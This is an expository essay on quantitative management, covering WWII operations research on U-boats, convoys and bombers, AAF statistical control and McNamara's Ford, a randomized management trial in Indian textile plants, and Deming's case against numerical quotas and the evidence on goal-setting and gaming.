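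By 1944, about 40 percent of attacks on visible U-boats sank their target. The new depth setting cannot explain the rise from 7 percent, because it was already in use. Timothy Walton, an independent scholar, describes several other changes. On its scientists' advice, Coastal Command had painted the undersides of its aircraft white so that U-boat lookouts would see them later against the sky. From April 1943, many U-boats also stayed on the surface to fight back with their guns, which made them easier to hit. The depth setting was an improvement, probably a large one, but nobody can precisely separate its effect from those of the other changes.

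### How many ships to put in a convoy

Naval doctrine favored small convoys, partly because a large one seemed to put too many ships at risk at once. Blackett's group at the Admiralty took up the question of convoy size while studying how well escort ships and aircraft protected merchant ships. They noticed that when U-boats attacked a convoy, the number of ships sunk hardly depended on the convoy's size.

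The Admiralty wanted ships to cross the ocean safely, so the right measure was the percentage lost of all the ships that sailed. An official who instead counted ships lost per attack would have concluded that convoy size made no difference. But if an attack sinks the same number of ships whatever the convoy's size, each ship in a convoy twice as large runs half the risk. In *Studies of War* (1962), Blackett gave the losses as 2.5 percent in convoys averaging 32 ships and 1.1 percent in convoys averaging 54, or about 0.8 ships per smaller convoy and 0.6 per larger one.

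Blackett wanted an explanation before he trusted the pattern. U-boats were almost as likely to find a small convoy as a large one, because even a large convoy covers very little of the ocean. Once past the escorts, a U-boat already had more targets than it could attack. Its chance of slipping past depended on how far apart the escorts were, and this could be worked out from geometry.

Merchant ships fill the area of a convoy, while escorts guard its perimeter. If the ships keep the same spacing, the area grows in proportion to the number of ships, *n*, and the perimeter grows in proportion to √*n*. Doubling the number of ships therefore requires only about 41 percent more escorts to guard the perimeter equally well. Suppose that two convoys of 40 ships have six escorts each. A single convoy of 80 would need eight or nine to keep the same spacing between escorts, which leaves at least three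 of the twelve to strengthen the defense. McCue writes in his review of *Blackett's War*, Stephen Budiansky's book about these scientists, that Blackett found the pattern in the data and another analyst then supplied the geometry.

American figures on attacks against North Atlantic convoys in 1941 and 1942 suggested how much the extra escorts were worth. The number of merchant ships sunk was roughly proportional to the number of U-boats in the pack and inversely proportional to the number of escorts, while the number of U-boats sunk was proportional to both. The number of U-boats sunk per merchant ship lost therefore rose with the square of the number of escorts, so doubling the escorts would quadruple this ratio. Morse and Kimball warn that the rule failed for very small and very large numbers. The data were also rough, because convoys with more escorts tended to meet packs of a different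 size.

Before recommending larger convoys, Blackett asked himself which size he would choose if his own children had to cross to America. The Admiralty accepted his advice in the spring of 1943. Losses fell sharply, and in May the Germans withdrew from the main convoy routes. Morse and Kimball thought stronger escorts had helped make attacks there unprofitable. But long-range aircraft, escort carriers and groups of warships that hunted U-boats all reached the Atlantic in strength at about the same time, and the Allies were reading many German naval signals. The case for larger convoys was sound, but the timing of the victory doesn't show how much they contributed.

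### Where to send the bombers

Long-range aircraft could protect convoys, but the RAF had built most of its heavy bombers to attack Germany. Analysts tried to compare the ways of using aircraft against U-boats in a single unit, the number of merchant ships saved per hundred sorties. (A sortie is one flight by one aircraft.) Morse and Kimball give these estimates for the second half of 1942:

| Use of aircraft | Ships saved per 100 sorties |
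|---|---|
| Escorting only convoys that U-boats were threatening | about 30 |
| Patrolling the Bay of Biscay | 4 to 5 |
| Escorting every convoy all the time | about 3 |
| Bombing U-boat bases in France | about 1 |

For the raids on bases, analysts estimated that some 1,100 sorties caused enough damage to keep U-boats in port for a total of 15 months. A U-boat on patrol sank about 0.8 ships a month, so the raids saved about 12 ships, or about one for every hundred sorties. The estimate for the bay depended more on judgment, since analysts had to decide how many merchant ships a sunken U-boat would otherwise have destroyed. They got eight by one method and six by another.

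Morse and Kimball advised treating very different tactics as equally good unless their results differed by a factor of about three or more. By that standard, protecting threatened convoys was clearly the best use of aircraft. Patrolling the bay and escorting every convoy were equally good, and patrolling the bay was clearly better than bombing the bases.

The calculation could not settle the larger question of how many bombers to divert from the campaign against Germany to protect ships. According to McCue's review, that choice involved doctrine, morality and rivalry between the services, and Blackett's analysis had no effect on it. The Allies reached a reasonable division only because the United States insisted on how they would use American-built bombers.

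Blackett also took part in a dispute over the bombing of German housing. On March 30, 1942, Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, sent Churchill a short calculation. German raids on Britain suggested that a ton of bombs dropped on a built-up area made 100 to 200 people homeless. A bomber could expect to drop about 40 tons before the Germans destroyed it, so each one would make 4,000 to 8,000 people homeless. Britain expected to have built 10,000 heavy bombers by mid-1943. If half their bombs hit the 58 largest German towns, where 22 million people lived, most of the inhabitants would lose their homes. Cherwell thought this would break the people's spirit.

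The multiplication is right, since 5,000 bombers at 4,000 people each already makes 20 million, but the critics attacked the assumptions. Sir Henry Tizard, a senior government scientist, thought the estimate of destroyed houses was five times too high, and Blackett thought it was six times too high. Blackett's main objection was that Cherwell had counted all the bombs these aircraft would ever drop as if they would fall by mid-1943, although many of the aircraft would only just have left the factory by then. C. P. Snow, whose *Science and Government* (1961) made the quarrel famous, wrote that postwar surveys showed the estimate was ten times too high.

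The Air Ministry had ordered attacks on residential areas six weeks before Cherwell wrote, so he was using his figures to defend an existing policy. He also left out the most important step, which was how the loss of homes would weaken the German war effort. Solly Zuckerman and J. D. Bernal had just surveyed the effects of German bombing on Hull and Birmingham and found no breakdown of morale in either city. Even an accurate estimate of homelessness would have been a weak proxy for what the government wanted.

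### Inside Bomber Command

RAF Bomber Command acquired its own research section in September 1941, under a civil servant named Basil Dickins. Freeman Dyson, later a prominent physicist, joined it in July 1943 at 19. In *A Failure of Intelligence*, Dyson (2006) recalls that the section did competent statistical work for a commander in chief, Sir Arthur Harris, who did not want to hear the results. Dickins's career depended on pleasing Harris. Dyson thought Dickins gave Harris "information rather than advice" and never seriously questioned Harris's tactics.

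One of Dyson's tasks was to estimate losses from collisions. The command wanted its aircraft to fly close together at night because German fighters could track a lone bomber more easily, but crews often drifted apart for fear of collisions. Dyson found seven reliable cases over Germany in which heavy bombers had collided and returned. On training flights over England, fatal collisions were three times as common as nonfatal ones. He assumed the same ratio over Germany, which gave 21 fatal collisions and 42 aircraft lost in about 60,000 sorties, or 0.07 percent. Total losses were usually about 5 percent per operation. The command was right that staying together was safer, and that would have been true even if the estimate had been badly wrong.

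The command was less accurate when it told crews that their chances would improve after the first few flights. A crew had to complete 30 operations, and at a loss rate of 5 percent only about one in five would survive them all. Dyson compared experienced and new crews on the same operations, so that differences in danger between targets would not mislead him, and found that they died at the same rate. The command never accepted this, and Dyson also blames himself and his section for not following it up. Many German fighters had upward-pointing guns and attacked bombers from below, where nobody on board could see them. Skill was little help against such an attack, so the finding might have led the scientists to discover the guns in time to do something about them.

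Because gunners rarely saw the fighters that killed them, Dyson and his superior, Reuben Smeed, concluded that the command should remove two gun turrets from each bomber. The aircraft would fly 50 miles an hour faster, and each would carry five men instead of seven. Dickins never pressed the idea on Harris. The proposal was promising, but the experience with merchant-ship guns is a reason for some caution, since gunners who almost never shoot anything down can still spoil an attack. The obvious test was to fly some bombers without the two turrets and compare their losses with those of the other bombers.

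Dyson's memoir *Disturbing the Universe* (1979) describes a much less controversial case. When the Germans shot down a Halifax bomber, about 25 percent of the crew survived, but only about 15 percent survived from a Lancaster, a newer and better aircraft. Dyson's colleague Mike O'Loughlin traced the difference to the escape hatch in the floor. The Lancaster's hatch was 22 inches wide, two inches narrower than the Halifax's, and a man wearing a parachute and heavy flying clothes could easily get stuck in it. O'Loughlin campaigned for a larger hatch, but the war was nearly over before the bureaucracy produced one.

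Dyson is a valuable source on what the section found, but a weaker one on what its chief told the commander, Harris. Dyson was a junior analyst writing about 60 years later, and he saw Harris mainly when the commander's car passed him on his bicycle.

Randall Wakelam, a historian and former Canadian air force officer, reached a more favorable verdict in *The Science of Bombing* (2009), which draws on the section's records. He found that Harris and his staff took the scientists seriously and relied on their work to improve navigation, accuracy and protection against German defenses. The Air Ministry account also credits the section with helping the command introduce radar aids and new tactics.

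Both pictures can be largely true. The section helped Bomber Command carry out what it had already decided to do, and this was difficult and took a great deal of research. Its records of successful advice on radar don't show that it could have persuaded Harris to give up his gunners, let alone to question the bombing of cities. This is a case of suboptimization, choosing what is best for one part of an organization by a criterion that may not serve the whole.

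### What made the difference

Nearly everyone accepted the objective of the campaign against the U-boats, because Britain could not continue the war without supplies from overseas. The officers in Bomber Command's headquarters could agree on getting more bombs onto a city while losing fewer aircraft. But the government and its advisers disagreed about whether destroying the city would do much to win the war, and no measure of bombing accuracy could settle that. Agreement alone isn't enough, though. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, judged his campaign by the tonnage it sank, wherever it could be found. This was a clear measure, and his opponents understood it well. Yet Walton notes that Dönitz did not turn to scientists for ways to improve his submarines until the summer of 1943, when he was already losing.

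Statistical analysis also requires many similar events. Morse and Kimball thought that operations research would make slow progress with great naval battles, which are rare and depend on too many things at once. Convoy crossings, attacks on submarines and bombing raids were far better suited to it. Dyson had tens of thousands of sorties to work with, so a shortage of cases cannot have caused Bomber Command's difficulties.

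Feedback was a more serious problem. Coastal Command could learn within months whether a new depth setting sank more U-boats, although its analysts had to be skeptical because crews tended to claim a kill whenever they dropped charges nearby. Bomber Command knew its losses by the next morning, so it could quickly see whether a change in tactics had reduced them. When it first used aluminum-coated paper strips to confuse German radar, it lost only 12 of 791 aircraft. Within a month the Germans had adapted and losses were back to 5 percent. But most of the crews who could have described the upward-firing guns were dead. The command could also photograph ruined streets, but nobody in Britain could observe how the damage affected German production or morale.

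The best-known successes involved changes that required few new resources. Morse and Kimball's simplest example is a line of soldiers waiting to clean their mess kits at two washtubs and two rinsing tubs. Washing took three times as long as rinsing, so an analyst suggested using three tubs for washing and one for rinsing. This let 50 percent more men through, and on most days the line disappeared. Similarly, larger convoys required no new ships. Commanders could try such changes and reverse them if they failed. But changes that needed few resources were not always easy to make. The 25-foot setting had to wait for a new fuse, and the Lancaster hatch for a change in production. Removing turrets would have needed less engineering than most improvements to a bomber, but it conflicted with a belief about gallant gunners defending their crewmates.

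Blackett thought it especially important that researchers be free to choose their own questions. He wrote that the research groups had found most of the "really vital problems" themselves, and the convoy study supports this, since it began as an assignment about escorts. Air Marshal John Slessor, who led Coastal Command in 1943, disagreed. He objected when Blackett and Williams recommended sending bombers to patrol the Bay of Biscay, and later wrote that scientists should "stick to their lasts". His doubts about forecasting battles by arithmetic had some merit, but McCue judges the scientists' predictions about the bay more right than wrong. Bomber Command's section also had some freedom to choose its questions. Probably nobody in authority asked Smeed and Dyson whether the gunners were useless, but they had no one who would take the answer to Harris.

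A good answer helps only if the commander will listen and the adviser is secure enough to bring bad news. Morse and Kimball observed that the convoy report would have had no effect if the analysts had given it to anyone but the authority that controlled convoys. Blackett was already a famous scientist with an academic post to return to, so he could threaten to resign, and the admirals respected him as a former officer. Dickins had neither advantage. Dyson thinks that Harris might have listened about the turrets if Dickins had pressed him, so the episode is weaker evidence that Harris was unwilling to be corrected than it first appears.

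Some historians think stories like these give the scientists too much credit. William Thomas argues in *Rational Action* (2015) that officers already collected evidence and debated tactics systematically, and that the analysts were useful because they joined and added to that work, not because they brought reason to a military that lacked it. The depth-charge case supports him, since Coastal Command's air staff already knew that surfaced U-boats were the best targets, and the lack of a suitable fuse caused much of the delay. The convoy case fits his argument less well, because Blackett's group found a pattern that contradicted naval doctrine, and the Admiralty changed its policy in response.

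## Statistical control in the Army Air Forces and at Ford

Another group of wartime analysts, separate from the operations researchers who studied how aircraft fought, counted the aircraft and practiced *statistical control*, which means managing an organization from a distance through standard reports. Every unit fills in the same forms at the same intervals, so headquarters can add up the figures, compare units and decide where to send people and equipment. A statistical controller asks what the organization has, where it is, and what is in surplus or short supply.

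The U.S. Army Air Forces (AAF) kept statistical control separate from operations research. According to The Strategy Bridge, the AAF's operations analysts were mostly civilians who advised commanding generals in the field. Statistical control also had little to do with the statistical quality control that Deming taught to manufacturers, despite the similar name.

### Counting an air force

The Air Corps had 1,600 officers in 1938. By March 1944 its successor, the Army Air Forces (AAF), had 2.4 million people. According to Acomb's *Statistical Control in the Army Air Forces* (1952), several offices had kept statistics before the war, but their forms varied so much that staff could seldom combine the results. In March 1942 the AAF created an Office of Statistical Control to replace these separate systems. Charles "Tex" Thornton, then in his twenties, ran it.

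The official history, *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, describes three of the office's forms. Form 127 listed every unit's personnel by military specialty. Form 120 was a daily inventory of aircraft. Form 34 recorded the number of planes on each combat mission, their flying time, the bombs, fuel and ammunition they used, and the losses on both sides. In Washington, clerks ran punched cards through sorting machines to find out, for example, how many spare engines the AAF had in Australia.

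Harvard Business School trained the officers who collected the figures, at $60 a man. Cadets spent most of their thirteen weeks in basic military training in Miami Beach and then studying statistics, AAF organization and supply at Harvard. Robert McNamara, who taught accounting there, later said the school had picked its students by machine-sorting the AAF's personnel cards by age, education and grades.

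Reports started at bases and combat groups and moved up the chain of command, and a statistical office at each level combined them. Time magazine, in a wartime article on the Harvard course, described a more direct route that bypassed the officers in between. The route matters because a commander who forwards figures about his own units has a reason to make them look better. A statistical officer had less reason to do this, although he also worked for the local commander.

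### What the office achieved

In a digest that the Army Air Forces (1945) published after the war, the office took credit for two decisions. In the fall of 1944 it compared the ratios of crews to heavy bombers in northwestern Europe and the Mediterranean, and the AAF moved crews to the Mediterranean to even them out. If a bomber needs 1.5 crews to fly as often as its mechanics can keep it ready, a theater with 1,000 bombers and 1,800 crews has 300 crews to spare, while one with 1,000 bombers and 1,200 crews is 300 short. Once both theaters report on the same form, the imbalance is easy to see and can be corrected without a theory of bombing.

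The AAF's other decision was to cut bomb production. Using the tonnage dropped in 1943, the office multiplied the number of available aircraft by their bomb load and rate of use, then added a generous reserve. Planned production was far higher than the result, and the office estimated that cutting it saved several billion dollars, a very large sum compared with the $38 billion that the AAF spent directly between mid-1940 and the end of the war. The reasoning is sound, but the size of the saving is uncertain because the office was describing its own work and its summary does not give the number of bombs canceled or their price.

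A former undersecretary of state, reviewing a biography of McNamara in The New York Review of Books, wrote that statistical control had shown that the B-17 bomber was more effective than the B-24, and that sending new B-29s to the Pacific, instead of B-17s from England, could save about 70 percent in lives, aircraft and fuel. These studies would have gone well beyond counting, since they compared alternative forces. But the reviewer gives no calculations, and the 70 percent figure was a forecast.

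McNamara joined the AAF himself and served in England, Asia and the Pacific. *The Outsider*, a profile in Invention & Technology, says that he got 30 percent more flying hours out of the B-29s by rescheduling crews and planes, but it cites no record of this. Flying hours also don't measure what the flights achieved. Interviewed for Morris's 2003 documentary *The Fog of War*, McNamara recalled that B-29s based in India had to carry fuel over the Himalayas to China before they could bomb Japan from there. Some used so much on the way that they had to take on fuel in China to get home. He said the whole operation "wasn't worth a damn". If the extra hours came from these flights, the rescheduling improved an operation that the AAF needed to stop, and did stop when it moved the bombers to the Mariana Islands.

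McNamara also described a study of why 20 percent of the bombers sent against Germany turned back before reaching their targets. Crews had to give a reason in their mission reports, and the analysts concluded that most of the reasons were excuses made out of fear. The fear was reasonable, since at a loss rate of 4 percent per mission, a crew had only about a 36 percent chance of completing its 25 missions. Curtis LeMay, then a colonel commanding a bomber group, announced that he would fly in the lead plane and court-martial any crew that turned back. McNamara says the rate of turning back dropped overnight. The study was closer to operations research than to counting. However, this account is McNamara's recollection at 85, and he misremembered LeMay's group as flying B-24s instead of B-17s.

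The most serious claim about McNamara's wartime work is that it helped bring about the firebombing of Japan. He wrote a report on the efficiency of the B-29s, which bombed inaccurately from high altitude, though few were lost. LeMay brought them down to about 5,000 feet and loaded them with incendiaries, and in one night in March 1945 they killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo. An Audioboom summary of an interview with the biographer William Taubman gives McNamara a "pivotal role" in the change. McNamara said he had been "part of a mechanism that in a sense recommended it", but he would not say that his report had given LeMay the idea. It is much less clear that LeMay needed McNamara's analysis than that McNamara analyzed the raids.

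### The Whiz Kids at Ford

In late 1945 Thornton offered Ford Motor Company a management team of ten AAF statistical officers, including himself and McNamara. Henry Ford II, who at 28 had just taken control of the company from his grandfather, hired them all. They became known as the Whiz Kids.

Ford had never had a certified audit. An accounting firm worked on one for a year and gave up. With the accounts in that state, nobody could have known very precisely how much money the company was losing, or where. McNamara said that Ford had barely broken even over the twenty years to 1946 and that fewer than ten of its top thousand executives had college degrees.

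The newcomers drew up organization charts and job descriptions and split the company into divisions. They also produced its first coordinated production schedule and its first cash-flow forecast. As in the AAF, people at headquarters could now compare parts of the organization they never saw. McNamara believed these methods would work anywhere. He said that running Ford, the Catholic Church or the Department of Defense was the same job once an organization reached a certain size.

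Ernest Breech, a senior executive hired from General Motors, fired Thornton in January 1948. Thornton went on to build Litton Industries, a conglomerate that the economist John Kay describes as based on the idea that the product hardly mattered if you controlled the numbers. McNamara became Ford's controller, the chief overseer of its finances, in 1949.

By 1955 Ford was selling only 67,000 fewer cars a year than Chevrolet. According to The Detroit Bureau, analysts at the time suspected that Ford had actually outsold Chevrolet, because Chevrolet had its dealers register unsold cars just before December 31. The financial controls probably helped Ford recover, since a company that cannot complete an audit will struggle to plan production or borrow from banks. But Americans after the war wanted more cars than Ford could build, and Breech and another General Motors veteran, Lewis Crusoe, had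 arrived in the same year as the Whiz Kids, so it is impossible to tell how much the controls contributed.

### What the controls cost

The best-known criticism is a story about leftover parts, often credited to David Halberstam's *The Reckoning* (1986), a history of Ford and Nissan. In the usual version, headquarters told plants to use up the parts for an old model before starting on a new one, and managers who couldn't do this hid the leftovers or dumped them in a river. The story is plausible and illustrates how such a target can fail, since headquarters sees the same drop in recorded stock whether a manager uses parts or gets rid of them. But it circulates as factory lore, without inventory records to show how many parts disappeared or how many plants did it, so it is weak evidence of how often Ford's target failed this way.

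The complaint that finance outranked engineering is better supported, partly because finance men agreed with it. Fred Secrest, who joined the finance department in 1948, told Invention & Technology that the engineers looked for someone who could stand up in a meeting and find the bad inference in McNamara's figures, but never found anyone. A later member of the finance staff described the staff in HuffPost as "the legendary group that ran Ford Motor Company".

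One dispute began when Ford's car bodies became too big for its old paint-drying ovens. McNamara didn't want to buy new ones, so he suggested building each car in two pieces, painting them and then welding them together. A manufacturing executive told him that this would badly weaken the car and that McNamara knew nothing about how Ford made its products. McNamara banned the executive from further meetings on the subject.

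The argument over the factories was more important. They were small and cramped, and postwar Fords were unreliable. From 1949 Crusoe pressed for a large renovation program to bring quality closer to Chevrolet's, and McNamara held it up by asking for study after study. In 1953 Henry Ford II approved $500 million, less than half of what Crusoe wanted. A controller ought to question a request for more than a billion dollars, and Crusoe may have asked for too much. But the cost of a new plant was easy to put in a table, while the future sales that Ford would lose through poor quality were not, and the people best placed to judge that risk were repeatedly overruled.

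### Did McNamara see only numbers?

The pollster Daniel Yankelovich later gave McNamara's name to the fallacy of ignoring whatever cannot easily be measured. Three of the cars Ford sold in McNamara's time help show whether he committed this fallacy at the company.

The Edsel, which lost Ford about $350 million between 1957 and 1959, was a project of Crusoe and other car enthusiasts, so it is a poor example of what happens when accountants design cars. McNamara opposed it from the start, though his political enemies liked to blame him for it. His objections were mostly matters of judgment. He said a new brand needed to offer buyers something established brands did not, and he doubted the styling. Once he was in charge of the car, he raised its price and soon recommended canceling it, and some historians think it might have survived without his maneuvers.

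The Falcon is more direct evidence for the value of measurement. Experienced Detroit executives assumed, without checking, that people bought the Volkswagen Beetle because they couldn't afford anything better. McNamara set up a market research department to find out who the buyers were, and many turned out to be professors, doctors and lawyers who could have afforded more. He used study after study to wear down colleagues who thought Ford could not make money on a small car. The Falcon went on sale in late 1959 at $1,912 and reached annual sales of 600,000.

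The 1956 safety campaign is the hardest to reconcile with the image of McNamara as a man who cared only about profit. He asked what caused deaths in crashes, found that Ford had almost no data, and turned to researchers at Cornell, who dropped human skulls in different kinds of packaging down stairwells. The 1956 Fords had stronger door latches and a steering wheel less likely to impale the driver, with seat belts and padded dashboards as options. Ford estimated that seat belts would prevent about half of all American road deaths, more than 20,000 a year, if everyone wore them.

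McNamara centered the division's advertising on safety. Chevrolet's lead grew to 190,000 cars, and Henry Ford II complained that "McNamara is selling safety, but Chevrolet is selling cars." For a while McNamara's job was in danger. One bad year doesn't prove that the safety message drove buyers away, especially since demand for seat belts had at first exceeded supply, but the industry took that year as proof for decades.

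McNamara measured things his competitors ignored, and he risked his career for a purpose that did not show up in profits, so the simple version of the charge against him is wrong. His real weakness at Ford was dealing with people whose knowledge he could not check in a table, such as the manufacturing executive who knew what welding would do to a painted car.

### A randomized trial in Indian textile plants

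The Whiz Kids' effect on Ford can't be isolated, because there was no second Ford without them for comparison. The economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues made a similar comparison among cotton-weaving firms near Mumbai, and published the first results in *Does Management Matter* (2013). Their study is the strongest modern evidence that management based on measurement can be profitable.

The trial covered 28 plants belonging to 17 family-owned firms with about 270 employees each. Defects were so common that checking and mending cloth took up 19 percent of factory labor, according to J-PAL's *Increasing Firm Productivity through Management Consulting Services in India*. Among the plants that would receive the full treatment, 93 percent already recorded defects, but only 29 percent monitored them daily or by type, and none had a standard way of analyzing the records and acting on them.

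The researchers randomly assigned firms to a treatment group or a control group. Consultants spent a month in plants from both groups, diagnosing problems and recommending changes from a list of 38 practices, such as routine loom maintenance, inventory records and daily meetings about quality. They stayed four more months in the treatment plants to help make the changes. Those plants increased their use of the practices by 38 percentage points, compared with 12 points in the control plants.

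Innovation Growth Lab reports that defects fell by about a third and inventory by about a sixth. Output rose by 9.4 percent relative to the control group, and productivity, which compares output with all the labor, capital and materials used, rose by about 17 percent. The researchers estimated that profit rose by $325,000 per plant per year, while the consulting cost $75,000 per treatment plant at reduced rates. These estimates are not very precise because the study covered only 17 firms, and an earlier version of *Does Management Matter* put the productivity gain at 11 percent.

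The trial tested a whole package, so it cannot separate the effect of measuring from that of cleaner floors and better-maintained looms. It also did not test inventory quotas set by a distant headquarters. The managers mostly used the figures to find problems with their own looms. Better information led owners to delegate more decisions to middle managers, whereas at Ford it had strengthened the head office.

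*Do Management Interventions Last* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) reports that the team returned to all 17 firms in 2017. The treatment plants had used 25 percent of the practices before the trial and 60 percent after it, but were now using 46 percent. The control plants had also slipped, from 40 percent to 32 percent. The researchers estimated that output per worker was 35 percent higher in the treated firms than in the control group. This estimate is less reliable than the earlier figures because the researchers could not afford to collect output data again and inferred output per worker from the number of looms per worker.

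The managers had kept the practices most closely tied to defects, stock and broken machines. No plant that had started recording defects by type, clearing out old stock or doing preventive maintenance had stopped. Managers had often dropped the wall displays of each weaver's daily efficiency and the daily meetings about quality. More than half of the practices that the treatment plants abandoned ended when a new plant manager took over.

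## Numerical quotas and Deming's case against them

The Indian mills kept the defect records, which helped managers find out what was wrong with the looms, but often dropped the efficiency displays, which compared people. The statistician W. Edwards Deming, who began teaching quality control to Japanese industry in 1950, argued that companies should study their processes and stop setting numerical targets for individual workers.

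A *numerical quota* is an amount of work that a person or group must complete in a set time, such as 25 telephone calls an hour. Taylor's quota of ten forgings a day came with a piece rate. Deming also rejected *management by objectives*, in which each manager works toward stated results that contribute to the business's overall goals.

### Drucker's idea of self-control

The management writer Peter Drucker made management by objectives famous in *The Practice of Management* (1954). In *What Results Should You Expect?*, he credited the DuPont Company with practicing it first, after the First World War.

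Drucker began with the premise that managers do not automatically work toward the same goal. A factory manager who thinks only about cost per unit, for example, may turn out thousands of items that nobody has ordered. Drucker wrote in *Management by Objectives and Self-Control* that each job must serve the objectives of the whole business, so everyone from the "big boss" to the production foreman needs clear objectives that state what his unit should produce. Managers propose their own objectives, and their superiors approve or reject them. Drucker accepted that the measures need not be exact, or even strictly numerical.

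He wanted this system to replace "management by domination" with self-control by giving managers the information they needed to judge and correct their own work. He admired General Electric, whose traveling auditors studied each unit and reported to the unit's manager, not to his superiors. Measurement used this way helps managers learn and gives them little reason to hide bad news.

Self-control in Drucker's scheme is fragile because the superior who approves a manager's objectives usually also decides on his pay and promotion. It lasts only as long as the superior chooses not to use the figures as a scorecard. Baudin (2012), in *Deming's Point 11.b of 14*, adds that Drucker said little about how to choose a measure, set its value or reach it, because he expected capable managers to work this out. Deming's attack fits the many companies that simply handed down numbers much better than it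 fits Drucker's book.

### Common causes and special causes

Deming's case depends on a theory of variation that he took from the physicist Walter Shewhart. No process gives exactly the same result every time. *Common causes* of variation affect everyone who works in a system. They include hasty design, poor materials, bad lighting, inadequate training and unreliable instruments. *Special causes* are specific to a particular worker, machine or event, such as one worn tool.

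When only common causes remain, the process is in *statistical control*. Results still vary, but randomly and within predictable limits. A *control chart* plots the results in order, with a line at their mean and limits usually three standard deviations above and below it. The limits are calculated from the output, not from a target. A point outside the limits is a signal to look for a special cause.

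In *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production* (1975), Deming explained that control limits help workers avoid two mistakes: adjusting a process that should be left alone, and failing to adjust one that needs it. The first mistake increases variation. If a machinist's parts vary randomly around the right size, and he resets the lathe after each part to cancel its error, each new part's error will be its own random error minus the previous part's. The variance doubles, and the typical error grows by about 41 percent. A manager who changes the instructions after every bad day makes the same mistake.

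A process can be in statistical control and still produce poor quality. A factory that spoils a fifth of its output every day may be stable, and its workers cannot reduce the spoilage by trying harder. At one trucking company, a single terminal recorded 7,911 cases of missing or damaged freight in 1974. Deming asked the company's manager how much of its trouble was the drivers' fault. The manager answered "All of it," and Deming took this as a guarantee that the losses would continue.

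### The argument against quotas

*Out of the Crisis* (1986), Deming's best-known book, bases its case against quotas on the claim that most variation comes from the system. In 1975 he had attributed 85 percent of trouble to the system. By the time of the book his estimate was 94 percent, according to the Deming Institute, which promotes his work. These estimates were impressions from his consulting, not measurements, and he said the earlier figures only indicated his experience. The true share must vary with the kind of work.

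Deming's next premise is that the people working in a system cannot change it. He gave the example of an airline reservation clerk who has to take 25 calls an hour while being courteous and not rushing anyone. Her computer is often slow and sometimes gives her no information, and only management can replace it.

If both premises hold, differences in individual results are mostly luck, and a quota rewards and punishes people for that luck. It also changes how they work. On a day when the computer is slow, the clerk can reach 25 calls only by cutting callers short. Curious Cat's *Deming on Management*, a website about his ideas, lists three ways to get a better figure: improve the system, distort the system or distort the data. Someone without the power to improve the system can only distort it or the data. Deming also thought quotas limited good workers. Managers often set the number at what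 an average worker can do, so the slower half cannot reach it, and pressure from colleagues keeps the faster half from exceeding it.

Deming concluded that companies should abolish quotas and put their effort into the process. In the Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points*, he tells managers to eliminate work standards on the factory floor, management by objective and numerical goals, and to substitute leadership. He called management by numerical goal "an attempt to manage without knowledge of what to do".

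Deming's conclusion is broader than his premises. They show that it is unfair and wasteful to judge a person by a number that mostly reflects the system, but not that a department should have no numerical goal for its own process. In a passage that the Deming Institute quotes, Deming himself thought personal goals were necessary, but objected to numerical goals set for other people "without a road map to reach the goal".

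### The red bead experiment

Deming demonstrated the argument in his seminars with a box of 4,000 wooden beads, 800 of them red. Martin, an accounting professor, describes how six volunteers, the "willing workers", took turns mixing the beads and dipping in a paddle with 50 holes. The customer accepted only white beads, so the standard was 50 white a day. Two inspectors independently counted the red ones. Deming played the foreman, praising workers who drew few red beads and scolding those who drew many.

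If every bead is equally likely to land in the paddle, the number of red beads follows a binomial distribution with *n* = 50 and *p* = 0.2:

- mean = *np* = 50 × 0.2 = 10
- standard deviation = √(*np*(1 − *p*)) = √8 ≈ 2.8
- control limits = 10 ± 3 × 2.83 ≈ 1.5 and 18.5

Any count from 2 to 18 is therefore consistent with a worker who did nothing unusual. On a typical day, the best of the six workers will draw about 6 red beads and the worst about 14. A foreman who did not know about the box would see one employee making more than twice as many defects as another, and would probably want to respond to the difference.

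The day's best worker has only a one-in-six chance of being the best again the next day, ignoring ties. Streaks are also weak evidence of skill. The chance that a given worker draws fewer than ten red beads four days in a row is about 4 percent, but with six workers there is about a one-in-five chance that at least one of them will do it. In some versions of the exercise, the foreman keeps only the three best workers, who then go back to averaging about ten.

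According to *The Read Beads* (2011), when a member of the audience said the mean must be ten, Deming replied that it was necessary to think and "not to assume what you don't know". Paint may make red beads slightly different in size or weight, and the paddle may pick up one kind more often. Edwards (1998), in *Deming's red bead experiment and mechanical sampling*, showed that the share of red beads drawn is an unbiased estimate of the defect rate of the whole process, which includes the paddle. The mean and limits should therefore come from the recorded counts. The University of Alberta's *The Red Bead Experiment* has students calculate them from the 24 results of six workers over four days.

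The experiment proves its point by construction, since skill cannot affect the count. In most jobs skill does affect results, and control limits can hide a real difference between people. If one worker's true defect rate were 15 percent instead of 20, his daily count would fall below the lower limit only about once in 340 days, so a manager looking at single days would call him average. Over 20 days, his mean would be about 7.5 against 10 for everyone else, a gap of more than four standard errors. Users of control charts also check for long runs on one side of the mean, partly to catch cases like this. To compare people fairly, a manager needs many results from people doing the same work under the same conditions, and most annual rankings are based on far less.

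### The evidence for goals, and for gaming

Edwin Locke, who defended Taylor, spent decades studying goals with fellow psychologist Gary Latham. In a 2002 summary of this research, they reported that people usually perform better with specific, difficult goals than when told to do their best. The effect is stronger when people are committed to the goal and get feedback, and weaker on complex tasks.

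One of their best-known field studies concerned drivers hauling logs for an Oklahoma timber company. Their trucks were carrying only about 60 percent of the legal maximum weight. The company set a goal of 94 percent and promised not to punish anyone who missed it. Within a few months the loads were at about 90 percent. There was no control group, but the change was large and lasted. Deming's second premise was false for this job, where the drivers decided how many logs to load, a scale showed them the result, and the legal limit kept them from overloading the trucks.

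In 2009 Lisa Ordóñez and three colleagues published *Goals Gone Wild*, which argued that managers prescribed goals too freely and ignored their side effects. At Sears, for example, a sales goal of $147 an hour led auto mechanics to overcharge customers and make unnecessary repairs. Locke and Latham replied angrily that the article relied on anecdotes and that the dangers it described were already known and avoidable. They were right that a few scandals cannot show how often goals do harm. But the critics also had experiments, including a 2004 study in which people made words out of letters and checked their own work. Those with a goal were more likely to overstate their results, especially when they fell just short of it.

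Field data show the same pattern at deadlines. The economist Paul Oyer found in 1998 that manufacturers' sales tend to rise at the end of the fiscal year and dip at the start of the next. Companies end their fiscal years in different months, so the time of year alone cannot explain this. Ian Larkin later studied a software company whose commission rates rose steeply with each salesperson's quarterly sales. Salespeople moved deals from one quarter to another and gave customers discounts to get them to sign in time. Larkin estimated that the resulting mispricing cost the company 6 to 8 percent of its revenue.

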